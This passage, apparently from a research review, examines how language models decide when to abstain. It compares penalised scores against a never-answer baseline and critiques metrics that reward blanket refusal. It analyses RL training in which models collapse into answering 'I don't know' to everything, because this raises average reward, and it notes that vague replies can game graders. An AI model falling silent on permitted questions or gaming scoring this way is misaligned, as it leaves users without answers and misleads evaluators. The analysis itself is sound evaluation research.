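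These are the penalised scores at L = 1, where abstain-all scores 0:

| L = 1 | Penalty unstated | Penalty stated | Unstated, with check | Stated, with check |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every score is above the baseline of 0, though three models only just beat it when they weren't told the penalty. Stating the penalty helped GPT-5 and Grok 4 most. They had answered about 44% and 47% of the questions incorrectly, so they had the most errors to avoid.

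At higher penalties, stating the rule was not enough. The "stated" columns below are Kalai and colleagues' results as Moon quotes them. The other columns are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, because a model that doesn't know the penalty gives the same replies at every penalty. The researchers describe the same rescoring in the notes to their public code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. Rounding could shift the calculated scores by up to 0.03 at L = 3 and 0.09 at L = 9.

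| | L = 3, unstated | L = 3, stated | L = 3, unstated with check | L = 9, unstated | L = 9, stated | L = 9, unstated with check |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.34 | −1.8 | −1.50 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −3.5 | −1.34 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −3.7 | −1.19 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −2.3 | −1.01 | −1.5 |

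Stating the penalty removed much of the shortfall, cutting Grok 4's from 0.92 to 0.17 at L = 3, but no model scored above 0. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. At L = 9, the prompt instructed Gemini 3 Pro to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be correct. Its score of −1.50 means that it answered at least 17% of all the questions incorrectly, and that at most about three quarters of its answers were right.

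At L = 3 with no stated penalty, the consistency check lifted one model, Gemini 3 Pro, clearly above the baseline, to about 0.34, while GPT-5 roughly tied with never answering. For every model except Claude Opus 4.5, asking twice without stating the penalty worked better at L = 3 than asking once and stating it. Combining the two should work better still, since Kalai and colleagues report that the check raised every model's score at every stated penalty. At L = 9, the check alone left all four models below 0.

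The identity of these models is slightly uncertain, because the paper lists GPT-5 but the notes to the code list GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better. On AA-Omniscience, for example, the best model's replies would beat the baseline even at a penalty of 9.

The smaller models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini scored below the baseline even at L = 1 when they weren't told the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, which put it 4.8 points below the baseline. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

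### Small models and the size of the penalty

A model that abstains more when told a scoring rule may be responding to the mention of abstention rather than to the penalty. Moon tested this on four open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) after each of three stages of training. With Kalai and colleagues' wording and t = 0.75 (L = 3), all 12 versions scored below the baseline, from −0.23 to −1.08.

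Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the 12 versions abstained.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although it should have raised abstention because it makes the penalty for a wrong answer nine times larger.

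The higher threshold didn't raise abstention, with or without the line. With the line, abstention was at 93%, which left little room for it to rise, but without the line there was plenty of room. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention was 24% when the prompt described the rule as a loss of three points per error, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only told the model it could say "I don't know".

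Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model declines a question when the threshold is 50%, it shouldn't answer the same question when the threshold is 90%, unless its confidence has changed. Without the extra line, the average version broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. Moon acknowledges that stating a different threshold might change a model's confidence, so some of these reversals may not be mistakes.

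One explanation is that the models have no good estimate of their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold much more in this test (0.46 and 0.31), but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

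The "I abstain" line lifted the models slightly above the baseline at low and moderate penalties, because they answered only a few questions and got most of those right. On harder questions, a model can abstain heavily and still score below the baseline. Moon tested the final version of OLMo 3 on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA questions, at t = 0.75 without the extra line. The model declined 88% of them and got the other 24 wrong, for a score of −0.36.

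Moon tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, on short factual questions. Moon is also a single independent researcher, who fixed the main hypotheses in advance but kept most of the record of this private. Kalai and colleagues' larger models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, so failing to respond to the threshold at all may be a weakness of small models. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model beats the baseline, though. With Kalai and colleagues' wording at t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33, while OLMo 3.1 32B scored −0.07.

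### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can take the decision away from the model. Moon's method has three steps:

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and record its best guess.
2. In a new conversation, ask the model whether that guess is correct, and read off the probability it assigns to "true".
3. Convert that number into a realistic probability using questions with known answers, and release the guess only if the result is above t.

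This guarantees that the system never answers more questions as the threshold rises. The table compares it with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions.

| | "I abstain" line: coverage | Selective accuracy | Penalised score | External threshold: coverage | Selective accuracy | Penalised score |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| t = 0.5 (L = 1) | 7% | 82% | 0.05 | 46% | 71% | 0.18 |
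| t = 0.75 (L = 3) | 9% | 84% | 0.03 | 17% | 82% | 0.05 |
| t = 0.9 (L = 9) | 8% | 81% | −0.05 | 4% | 89% | 0.01 |

The external threshold clearly does better than the other method at L = 1, where it releases more than six times as many answers. At L = 3 the difference is too small to be sure of, and at L = 9 the external threshold barely beats never answering. Its advantage at L = 1 probably comes from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that it picked better ones when both methods answered the same number.

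These results also overstate the method's performance, because Moon did the conversion in step 3 with labelled questions from the test itself. In the transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA described earlier, the method fell below the baseline at t = 0.75 and scored 0.28 less than the "I abstain" line. Using the raw probabilities without the conversion was worse, with an average score of −0.40 at t = 0.75. Calibration needn't take many examples, however. On OLMo 3 7B, the method scored just below the baseline at this threshold with 100 labelled questions and just above it with 200.

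### Where the studies of stated penalties disagree

None of the studies discussed here found that models adjust to a stated penalty as much as the scoring rule requires, and the studies differ on whether models adjust at all.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical examinations and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong scores an average of −9.1 per question.

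Wang and colleagues, whose rescoring of Humanity's Last Exam appears above, also found that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty. But according to Moon's summary of the field, Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025) found that leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would maximise their scores. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues, whose study infers a model's confidence threshold from its abstentions, found that large models abstained more as the threshold in the prompt rose. GPT-4o was still far too cautious, though, abstaining on 47% of questions even when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

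Differences in the questions may explain some of this. SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts, which a model may detect as unfamiliar. On a mathematics problem, a model reasons its way to a definite answer and may have high confidence in it even when it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues also used a newer generation of models than Mohamadi and colleagues did. Stating a confidence threshold instead of a penalty probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results from a small test with penalties, and Moon's abstention rates were close under the two wordings (20% and 24%).

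The studies also disagree about rewards for abstaining. *I-CALM*, by Zong and colleagues (2026), found that models' willingness to answer depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues' wording offers such a reward, yet Moon's models hardly reacted when the reward rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that both findings can be right if the presence of a reward matters more than its size.

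### Why training can end in silence

If models don't follow a penalty in the prompt, developers can build it into training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions, a grader gives each reply a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never score lower than an abstention. A natural fix is to give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The average reward is then the penalised score with L = 1, and never answering earns 0.

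Suppose a model answers every practice question. It is right 80% of the time on half of them, for an average reward of 0.6, and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of −0.8. Its overall average is −0.1. The best policy is to answer only the easier half, which averages 0.3 over all the questions, but to learn this the model has to tell the two halves apart. Saying "I don't know" more often on every question is a much simpler change, and it immediately raises the average from −0.1 towards 0. This looks like progress on a chart of the average reward, even though the model has not learned which questions to answer.

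The model may then be unable to recover. If it answers with probability a, and an answer earns g on average, its average reward is a × g. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, and the effect of a small change in the log-odds on the average reward is

a(1 − a)g.

This signal shrinks towards 0 as the answer rate a does. A model that answers half the time gets a signal of 0.25g, while one that answers 1% of the time gets about 0.01g. Even if answering a particular question would now earn a high reward, the model answers it too rarely to learn this.

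Developers usually add a term that penalises a model for drifting away from its original behaviour. The standard measure of drift, KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to the new model's replies. It might seem that this would stop a model that used to answer from falling silent. For the simple model above, the pull back towards its original behaviour is

βa(1 − a)(v₀ − v),

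where v is the log-odds of answering, v₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the term. It contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it fades together with the reward signal.

The two forces balance at v = v₀ + g/β. With g = −0.3 and β = 0.1, the log-odds of answering fall by 3, so a model that answered half the time would answer about 5% of the time. With β = 0.001, which some of the training runs described below used, the log-odds fall by 300, and in practice the model never answers.

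*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this collapse for models that face many questions at once. Its theorem starts from a model whose average training reward is negative, meaning that it scores below the abstain-all baseline. Some theoretical work uses a penalty on changes to the model's weights as a stand-in for KL divergence. Che and colleagues show that this makes training look safer than it is, because real KL divergence does less to prevent collapse than the weight penalty does.

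Rescaling the rewards doesn't help with GRPO, a common training procedure. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 therefore give the same signal as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal under either scale, and the model learns nothing from that question.

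### Training at a fixed penalty

The collapse isn't inevitable. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. They trained a separate copy for each penalty from 0 to 20 and called the method Reinforced Hesitation.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it learned to decline 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and errors became rare. At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80 but had fallen to about 10% by step 300, while the model kept declining nearly all the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle and kept doing so.

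The recovery at a penalty of 10 suggests that the model still tried enough easy puzzles to learn that answering them increased its reward. At a penalty of 20, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. Early in training, a model may be that reliable on very few puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues also deducted half the penalty for badly formatted or overlong replies. This made attempting a long solution even riskier, while "I don't know" is short and easy to format.

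The model trained with a penalty of 10 beat the baseline even when scoring deducted 20 points per error, with a score of 0.56. The copy trained with no penalty scored −2.36.

The larger Qwen3.5-4B had less dramatic results on competition mathematics. The next table gives scores per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Break-even penalty | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 | Score at L = 20 |
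| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 77 | −25 | −139 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | 14 | 81 | 25 | −37 |
| 10 | 63 | 2.75 | 23 | 60 | 35 | 8 |
| Abstain-all | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training at a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost only one right answer per hundred, enough for the model to beat the abstain-all baseline when scored at a penalty of 10. When the scoring penalty is 20, only the copy trained at a penalty of 10 beats the baseline. That copy declines about a third of the questions, which makes it the worst of the three when the penalty for errors is low.

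Asking a model again after it abstains can undo some of this caution. Mohamadi and colleagues took the copy trained at a penalty of 1 and asked it each puzzle until it answered, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. If the remaining replies were all wrong, errors rose from 3% to 7%. Asking again would then add 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 puzzles, which raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 3.75.

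### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

TruthRL applies GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. According to Pan and colleagues, its developers reported that this cut false answers by 19.1%. These rewards fix the threshold at 0.5, so the method trains a model only for a penalty of 1.

Pan and colleagues' own method, TIAR, keeps these rewards. After GRPO turns them into training signals, TIAR adds 1 − 2p to the signal for each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers to the same question that were right.

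Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong answers and one abstention. Under plain GRPO, the abstention gets a signal of about +0.44. TIAR adds 0.43, roughly doubling the signal, because p, the share of attempted answers that are right, is 2/7. On a question with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, TIAR changes the signal from −0.90 to −1.61. TIAR therefore encourages abstention more strongly on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it more strongly on questions the model usually gets right. The threshold for favoring abstention stays at p = 0.5, where the added term is 0.

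Building the adjustment into the reward worked less well. It changed the average that GRPO subtracts from each reply's reward, which weakened the signal for rare right answers to hard questions. Average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than TruthRL's.

TIAR should make collapse less likely, because it discourages abstaining on questions the model can answer. It can't reverse a complete collapse, though, because if all eight replies are abstentions, there are no attempts from which to calculate p, and the method adds nothing.

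The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. TIAR had a better combined measure of missed and unnecessary abstentions on 17 of 31 question sets that test abstention. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, on 656 questions, so chance could account for that difference. At 0.3 of its normal strength, the adjustment made the results much worse than either full strength or none, which is hard to explain except as an unstable training run. The combined measure also doesn't show whether either method would beat the abstain-all baseline under a penalty.

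### Keeping a model from collapsing

The theory and the experiments both support training on questions and penalties that leave answering worthwhile on average. A developer can measure the model's break-even penalty before training and start below it. In the example with two kinds of question, the model averages −0.1 at a penalty of 1 but +0.175 at a penalty of 0.5, so at the lower penalty abstaining on every question would no longer raise its score. Adding easier questions has the same effect. The developer could raise the penalty once the model has learned to tell the questions apart.

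Tracking abstention on easy questions separately also helps. In Mohamadi and colleagues' runs, an average reward near 0 would not have shown whether a model was declining hard puzzles or declining everything. Their run at a penalty of 10 shows that a spike in abstention can be temporary, so stopping training at the first spike might discard a good model.

Another option is to train without rewards. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models to imitate a frozen copy of themselves. Only the frozen copy's prompt included an instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The training set was a single problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial rate missing.

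After ten updates, Qwen3-4B declined 86% of the unanswerable questions in a 744-question test, up from 47%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell only from 90.6% to 87.1%. Its overall score rose from 67% to 87%. Abstain-all would score about 54%, the share of questions that were unanswerable. Imitation doesn't push a model to abstain more than the copy it imitates, although Qwen3-4B did overshoot a little and declined 3.2% of the answerable questions. The method teaches a model to detect missing information, and Li and Gu's test had no penalty for errors, so it doesn't show how the model would handle facts it has only partly learned.

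### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and the right penalty varies from user to user. A single model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt would be more useful, but attempts to train one have had limited success so far.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 chosen at random and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with a 34-point range across the separately trained copies. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the adjustable one. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. Moon cites a similar result for the method of Jiayun Wu and colleagues, which uses the rewards 1, 2t −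 1 and −1 listed earlier among the equivalent scales. The model's decisions changed little with the t stated in the prompt.

Instead of using rewards, Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, based on calibrated estimates of the model's chance of being right. It then answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5, but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. At t = 0.75 it answered only 1%, so its score of 0.004 was indistinguishable from that of never answering. With an added request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered more than 93% at the same threshold, so its caution depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

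Training at four thresholds instead of two gave a more sensible pattern. Coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the model beat the baseline at t = 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training. It still only matched the baseline at 0.75, and it still answered nearly everything when asked for a short reply. Two-threshold training worked better on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. It raised the score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, though Moon ran this only once, on 500 questions.

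## Which metrics hide a system that never answers?

A system that never answers gets a perfect score on abstention recall, hallucination rate and truthfulness. It scores 0 on plain accuracy, c@1 and the SimpleQA F-score, but 0 is the lowest possible score on those metrics, so they can't show that another system did worse than never answering.

### Metrics that give it full marks

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a system declines. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made it the main measure in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of more than 35,000 prompts. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and settled on 20, including three they made by deleting the background information from science and mathematics problems. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, rests on a false assumption, depends on recent events, asks for an opinion or leaves out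 essential information. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg/kg without knowing the dog's weight.

The 20 models they tested had average recalls between 0.43 and 0.71. Abstain-all would have scored 1. Size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring 0.66 at 8 billion parameters and 0.68 at 405 billion. Further training in step-by-step reasoning lowered recall. The reasoning model s1.1 scored 0.43, against 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B, the model its developers started from, although its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 0.75 to 0.80. (These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

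We can't tell from recall whether s1.1 became worse at recognizing unanswerable questions or more willing to answer everything. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working on a question and then gave a definite answer anyway.

Abstention precision would expose a system that declines too much. It is the share of a system's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, so for abstain-all it equals u, the share of all questions that are unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues measured precision but focused on recall, because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. A later run of *AbstentionBench* in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, casts some doubt on that finding. On a sample of 2,104 questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.657 and a precision of only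 0.542.

Abstention F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean. With a recall of 1 and a precision of u, abstain-all scores

F1 = 2u / (1 + u),

which is 0.67 when half the questions are unanswerable. Llama's F1 in the Inspect Evals run was 0.594, so never answering would have beaten it if more than about 42% of the questions were unanswerable. Several of the datasets pair each question with a copy that lacks the background information, which makes exactly half of their questions unanswerable.

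F1 also encourages too much caution. Declining one more question raises F1, on average, if the chance that the question is unanswerable is more than half the current F1. When F1 is 0.594, declining a question with a 30% chance of being unanswerable raises it on average.

Hallucination rates also hide a system that never answers. Abstain-all gives no wrong answers, so its rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard would be 0%, compared with 4% for the best model.

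The 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that a model replying "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they also measure whether answers are informative. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which also used the test, gave its raters the same distinction between truthful and informative answers.

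| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Best model in 2021 (GPT-3) | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
| Abstain-all | 100% | 0% |

Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on its truthfulness but not on the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The combined measure also matters for the study's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. Larger models were also more informative, so some of the smaller models' advantage may have come from saying less. That can't explain all of it, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that gave them no way to decline.

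### Metrics with no value at zero coverage

Selective accuracy and selective risk (the share of attempted answers that are wrong) are both undefined for abstain-all. An evaluator who records them as 0 gives the baseline the worst possible selective accuracy and the best possible selective risk.

Researchers often report selective risk at many levels of coverage instead of one. They rank a system's answers by confidence, accept only the most confident one, then the top two, and so on until they have accepted them all. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes as a common way to assess systems that can decline. A smaller area under the curve is better.

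The risk-coverage curve has no value at zero coverage and is erratic just above it. With one accepted answer, selective risk is either 0% or 100%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area under the curve therefore gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. They propose a generalized risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by all questions instead of only the attempted ones. This risk is 0 at zero coverage and changes gradually as coverage increases.

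Suppose a system gets nine out of ten questions right. The table averages each kind of risk over coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

| Position of the one wrong answer | Average selective risk | Average generalized risk |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Most confident | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| Second most confident | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| Least confident | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the mistake from first place to second cuts the average selective risk by a third and the average generalized risk by a tenth. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and switching from selective to generalized risk changed the top three on five of them.

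At a single confidence cutoff, generalized risk is the share of all questions answered wrongly, so a system that never answers scores 0, the best possible. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve avoids this because it includes the point where the system answers everything. But the area doesn't depend on which cutoff the developer chose, so a product with an excellent area could still have a cutoff so high that it never answers.

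### Metrics that give it zero or chance level

Balanced accuracy on the decision to abstain averages two rates: the share of unanswerable questions that a system declines and the share of answerable ones that it attempts. Abstain-all gets 100% and 0%, for a score of 0.5. Answer-all also gets 0.5, and so, on average, does a system that declines at random. Unlike abstain-all's abstention F1, this score doesn't depend on u. An evaluator needs results for both kinds of question to calculate balanced accuracy, and *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table for recording them. Balanced accuracy doesn't check whether the attempted answers are correct, so it has to accompany a measure that does.

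Plain accuracy gives abstain-all 0, and two other metrics keep that 0 while giving some credit for caution. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) proposed c@1, which treats each unanswered question as if the system would have got it right at its overall rate of correct answers. With c correct answers and m unanswered questions out of N,

c@1 = (c + m × c/N) / N.

In the ten-question example from the start, the system gave four correct answers and three wrong ones, and abstained three times. Each abstention earns 0.4, the fraction of all ten questions it answered correctly, so its c@1 is (4 + 1.2)/10 = 0.52. The same model gets 0.50 when it answers everything. An abstain-all system has no correct answers, so its abstentions earn nothing and its c@1 is 0.

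Wei and colleagues, who designed SimpleQA, summarize results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of plain accuracy and selective accuracy. With c correct answers, i wrong ones and m questions not attempted,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + m).

Selective accuracy is undefined for abstain-all, but this form of the F-score formula gives it a score of 0. In the ten-question example, the selective system has an F-score of 8/17, or 0.47, and answer-all has 0.50. The F-score therefore ranks answer-all first, while c@1 ranks the selective system first.

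Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower, because an extra guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would raise its expected score. For a system that has answered nothing, any guess with a chance above zero would do so.

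They suggest the penalised score as an alternative without this loophole, though it requires a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of penalty. The next table applies a penalty of 1 to four of the eight models they tested.

| | Correct | Wrong | F-score | Penalised score, L = 1 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
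| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| Abstain-all | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

All eight models score above abstain-all on the F-score but below it on the penalised score, with a penalty of 1. GPT-4o is well ahead of Claude 3 Haiku on the F-score but behind it on the penalised score.

A system can get the abstain-all baseline's score without ever saying "I don't know". SimpleQA's grader also counts a reply as not attempted if it is too vague to contradict the right answer, such as "more than 50k" for 120,000. *Cortex* used similar grades in October 2026.

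### Abstain accuracy

Abstain accuracy, used in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), gives a point for each correct answer and for each abstention on a question the model would have got wrong. Wrong answers and other abstentions earn nothing.

A system that never answers earns a point for every question the model would have got wrong. If the model's accuracy when it answers everything is a, abstain-all scores 1 − a and answer-all scores a. A model that would get 20% of the questions right can score 0.80 by always abstaining, the same as a model that answers everything and gets 80% right. Both baselines therefore depend on the model's underlying performance, although Feng and colleagues describe the metric as independent of it.

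Abstain accuracy can hide a system that never answers, but subtracting the abstain-all baseline fixes this. Suppose A is the share of questions answered correctly, W the share answered wrongly and D the share rightly declined. Abstain accuracy is A + D. The baseline is W + D, because declining is correct for every question the model would get wrong. The difference is A − W, which is the penalised score with L = 1.

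Feng and colleagues report both abstain accuracy and A − W, so we can check which methods beat never answering. On Knowledge Crosswords, a set of questions that require several linked facts, they tested 13 methods of deciding when Mistral-7B should abstain. A − W was negative for all 13, so never answering would have beaten every one. The best method had an abstain accuracy of 0.805, lower than the 0.888 that abstaining on every question would have scored.

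A fourteenth method, which trained models on examples of abstention, ended up abstaining on every question in this dataset, so Feng and colleagues sensibly showed a dash instead of a score. But a method that abstains on nearly every question can still get an ordinary score. When they used the model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, it answered only about 4% of the questions and scored 0.705. When they instead used the probabilities it assigned to its answers, it answered about 70% and scored 0.397.

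Abstain accuracy is still in use. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for a method that tries to reconstruct the question from a model's reasoning and abstains if the result doesn't match the original. The method averaged between 0.70 and 0.76 on four models and beat five other methods in 33 of 36 comparisons. None of the five was abstain-all or answer-all. The scores of those two policies, a and 1 − a, add up to 1, so one of them must average at least 0.5 over the nine datasets. With the model phi-4, two of the five methods averaged less than that, at 0.484 and 0.491, so they were weak baselines.

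### Scoring the whole distribution

A multiple-choice answer reveals only which option a model preferred. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes scoring the probabilities that the model assigns to every option, including "I don't know". In its default form, the Distributional Correctness Score is

DCS = (probability on the correct option − probability on wrong options) × (1 − probability on "I don't know").

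A model that puts 100% on "I don't know" scores 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Plain accuracy would treat two models alike if both put 40% on the correct option, but their scores here also depend on how they split the other 60%. If the first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", it scores −0.19. If the second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", it scores 0.12.

Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks. All six averaged below 0, from −0.08 to −0.22, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below 0. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest single score, 0.19 on a general knowledge test where its accuracy was 68%.

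This score discourages a model from expressing partial confidence. Suppose a model's preferred option has probability q of being correct, and the model puts probability x on that option and the rest on "I don't know". It scores x² if the option is right and −x² if it is wrong, for an average of (2q − 1)x². With q = 0.8, the average is 0.60 for x = 1, 0.38 for x = 0.8 and 0.15 for x = 0.5. The best strategy is to put everything on the preferred option if q is above 0.5 and everything on "I don't know" if it is below.

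Burns acknowledges that DCS isn't a proper scoring rule, which would give honest probabilities the best expected score. This weakens the claim that DCS encourages models to express genuine uncertainty. A model trained to maximise DCS would learn the same threshold of 0.5 as one trained with a penalty of 1. DCS also requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of options, so it can't be used in many tests of chatbots.

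DCS is more useful as a diagnostic. Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of 0% on COPA, a test with two options per question, but a DCS of 0.029. It had presumably ranked "I don't know" first on nearly every question. In use it would behave almost exactly like abstain-all, but it gave slightly more of the remaining probability to the right answers than to the wrong ones.

### What a zero can hide

A metric that scores an abstain-all system 0 may also undervalue sensible caution. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. A cautious version answers only 15, all correctly.

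| | Plain accuracy | F-score | c@1 | Abstain accuracy | Penalised score, L = 1 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Cautious version | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Answer-all | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Abstain-all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

Plain accuracy, the F-score and c@1 all rank answer-all above the cautious version, even though answer-all gives 70 wrong answers. Abstain accuracy gives the cautious version credit for avoiding those errors, but gives abstain-all most of the same credit. The penalised score ranks the cautious version first and still gives abstain-all 0, because wrong answers can push a score below 0. Paired accuracy also gives abstain-all 0, but it gives no credit for a correct refusal if the agent fails the other task in the pair.

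The final table compares abstain-all with a system that answers every question and is always wrong. A metric that gives both the same score can't distinguish never answering from always answering wrongly. In the row for abstain accuracy, a is the accuracy the abstain-all model would have if it had to answer.

| Metric | Abstain-all | Always answers, always wrong | Best possible |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
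| Abstention recall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstention precision | u | undefined | 1 |
| Abstention F1 | 2u/(1 + u) | 0 | 1 |
| Hallucination rate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truthful and informative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selective accuracy | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| Selective risk | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| Generalized risk at one cutoff | 0 | 1 | 0 |
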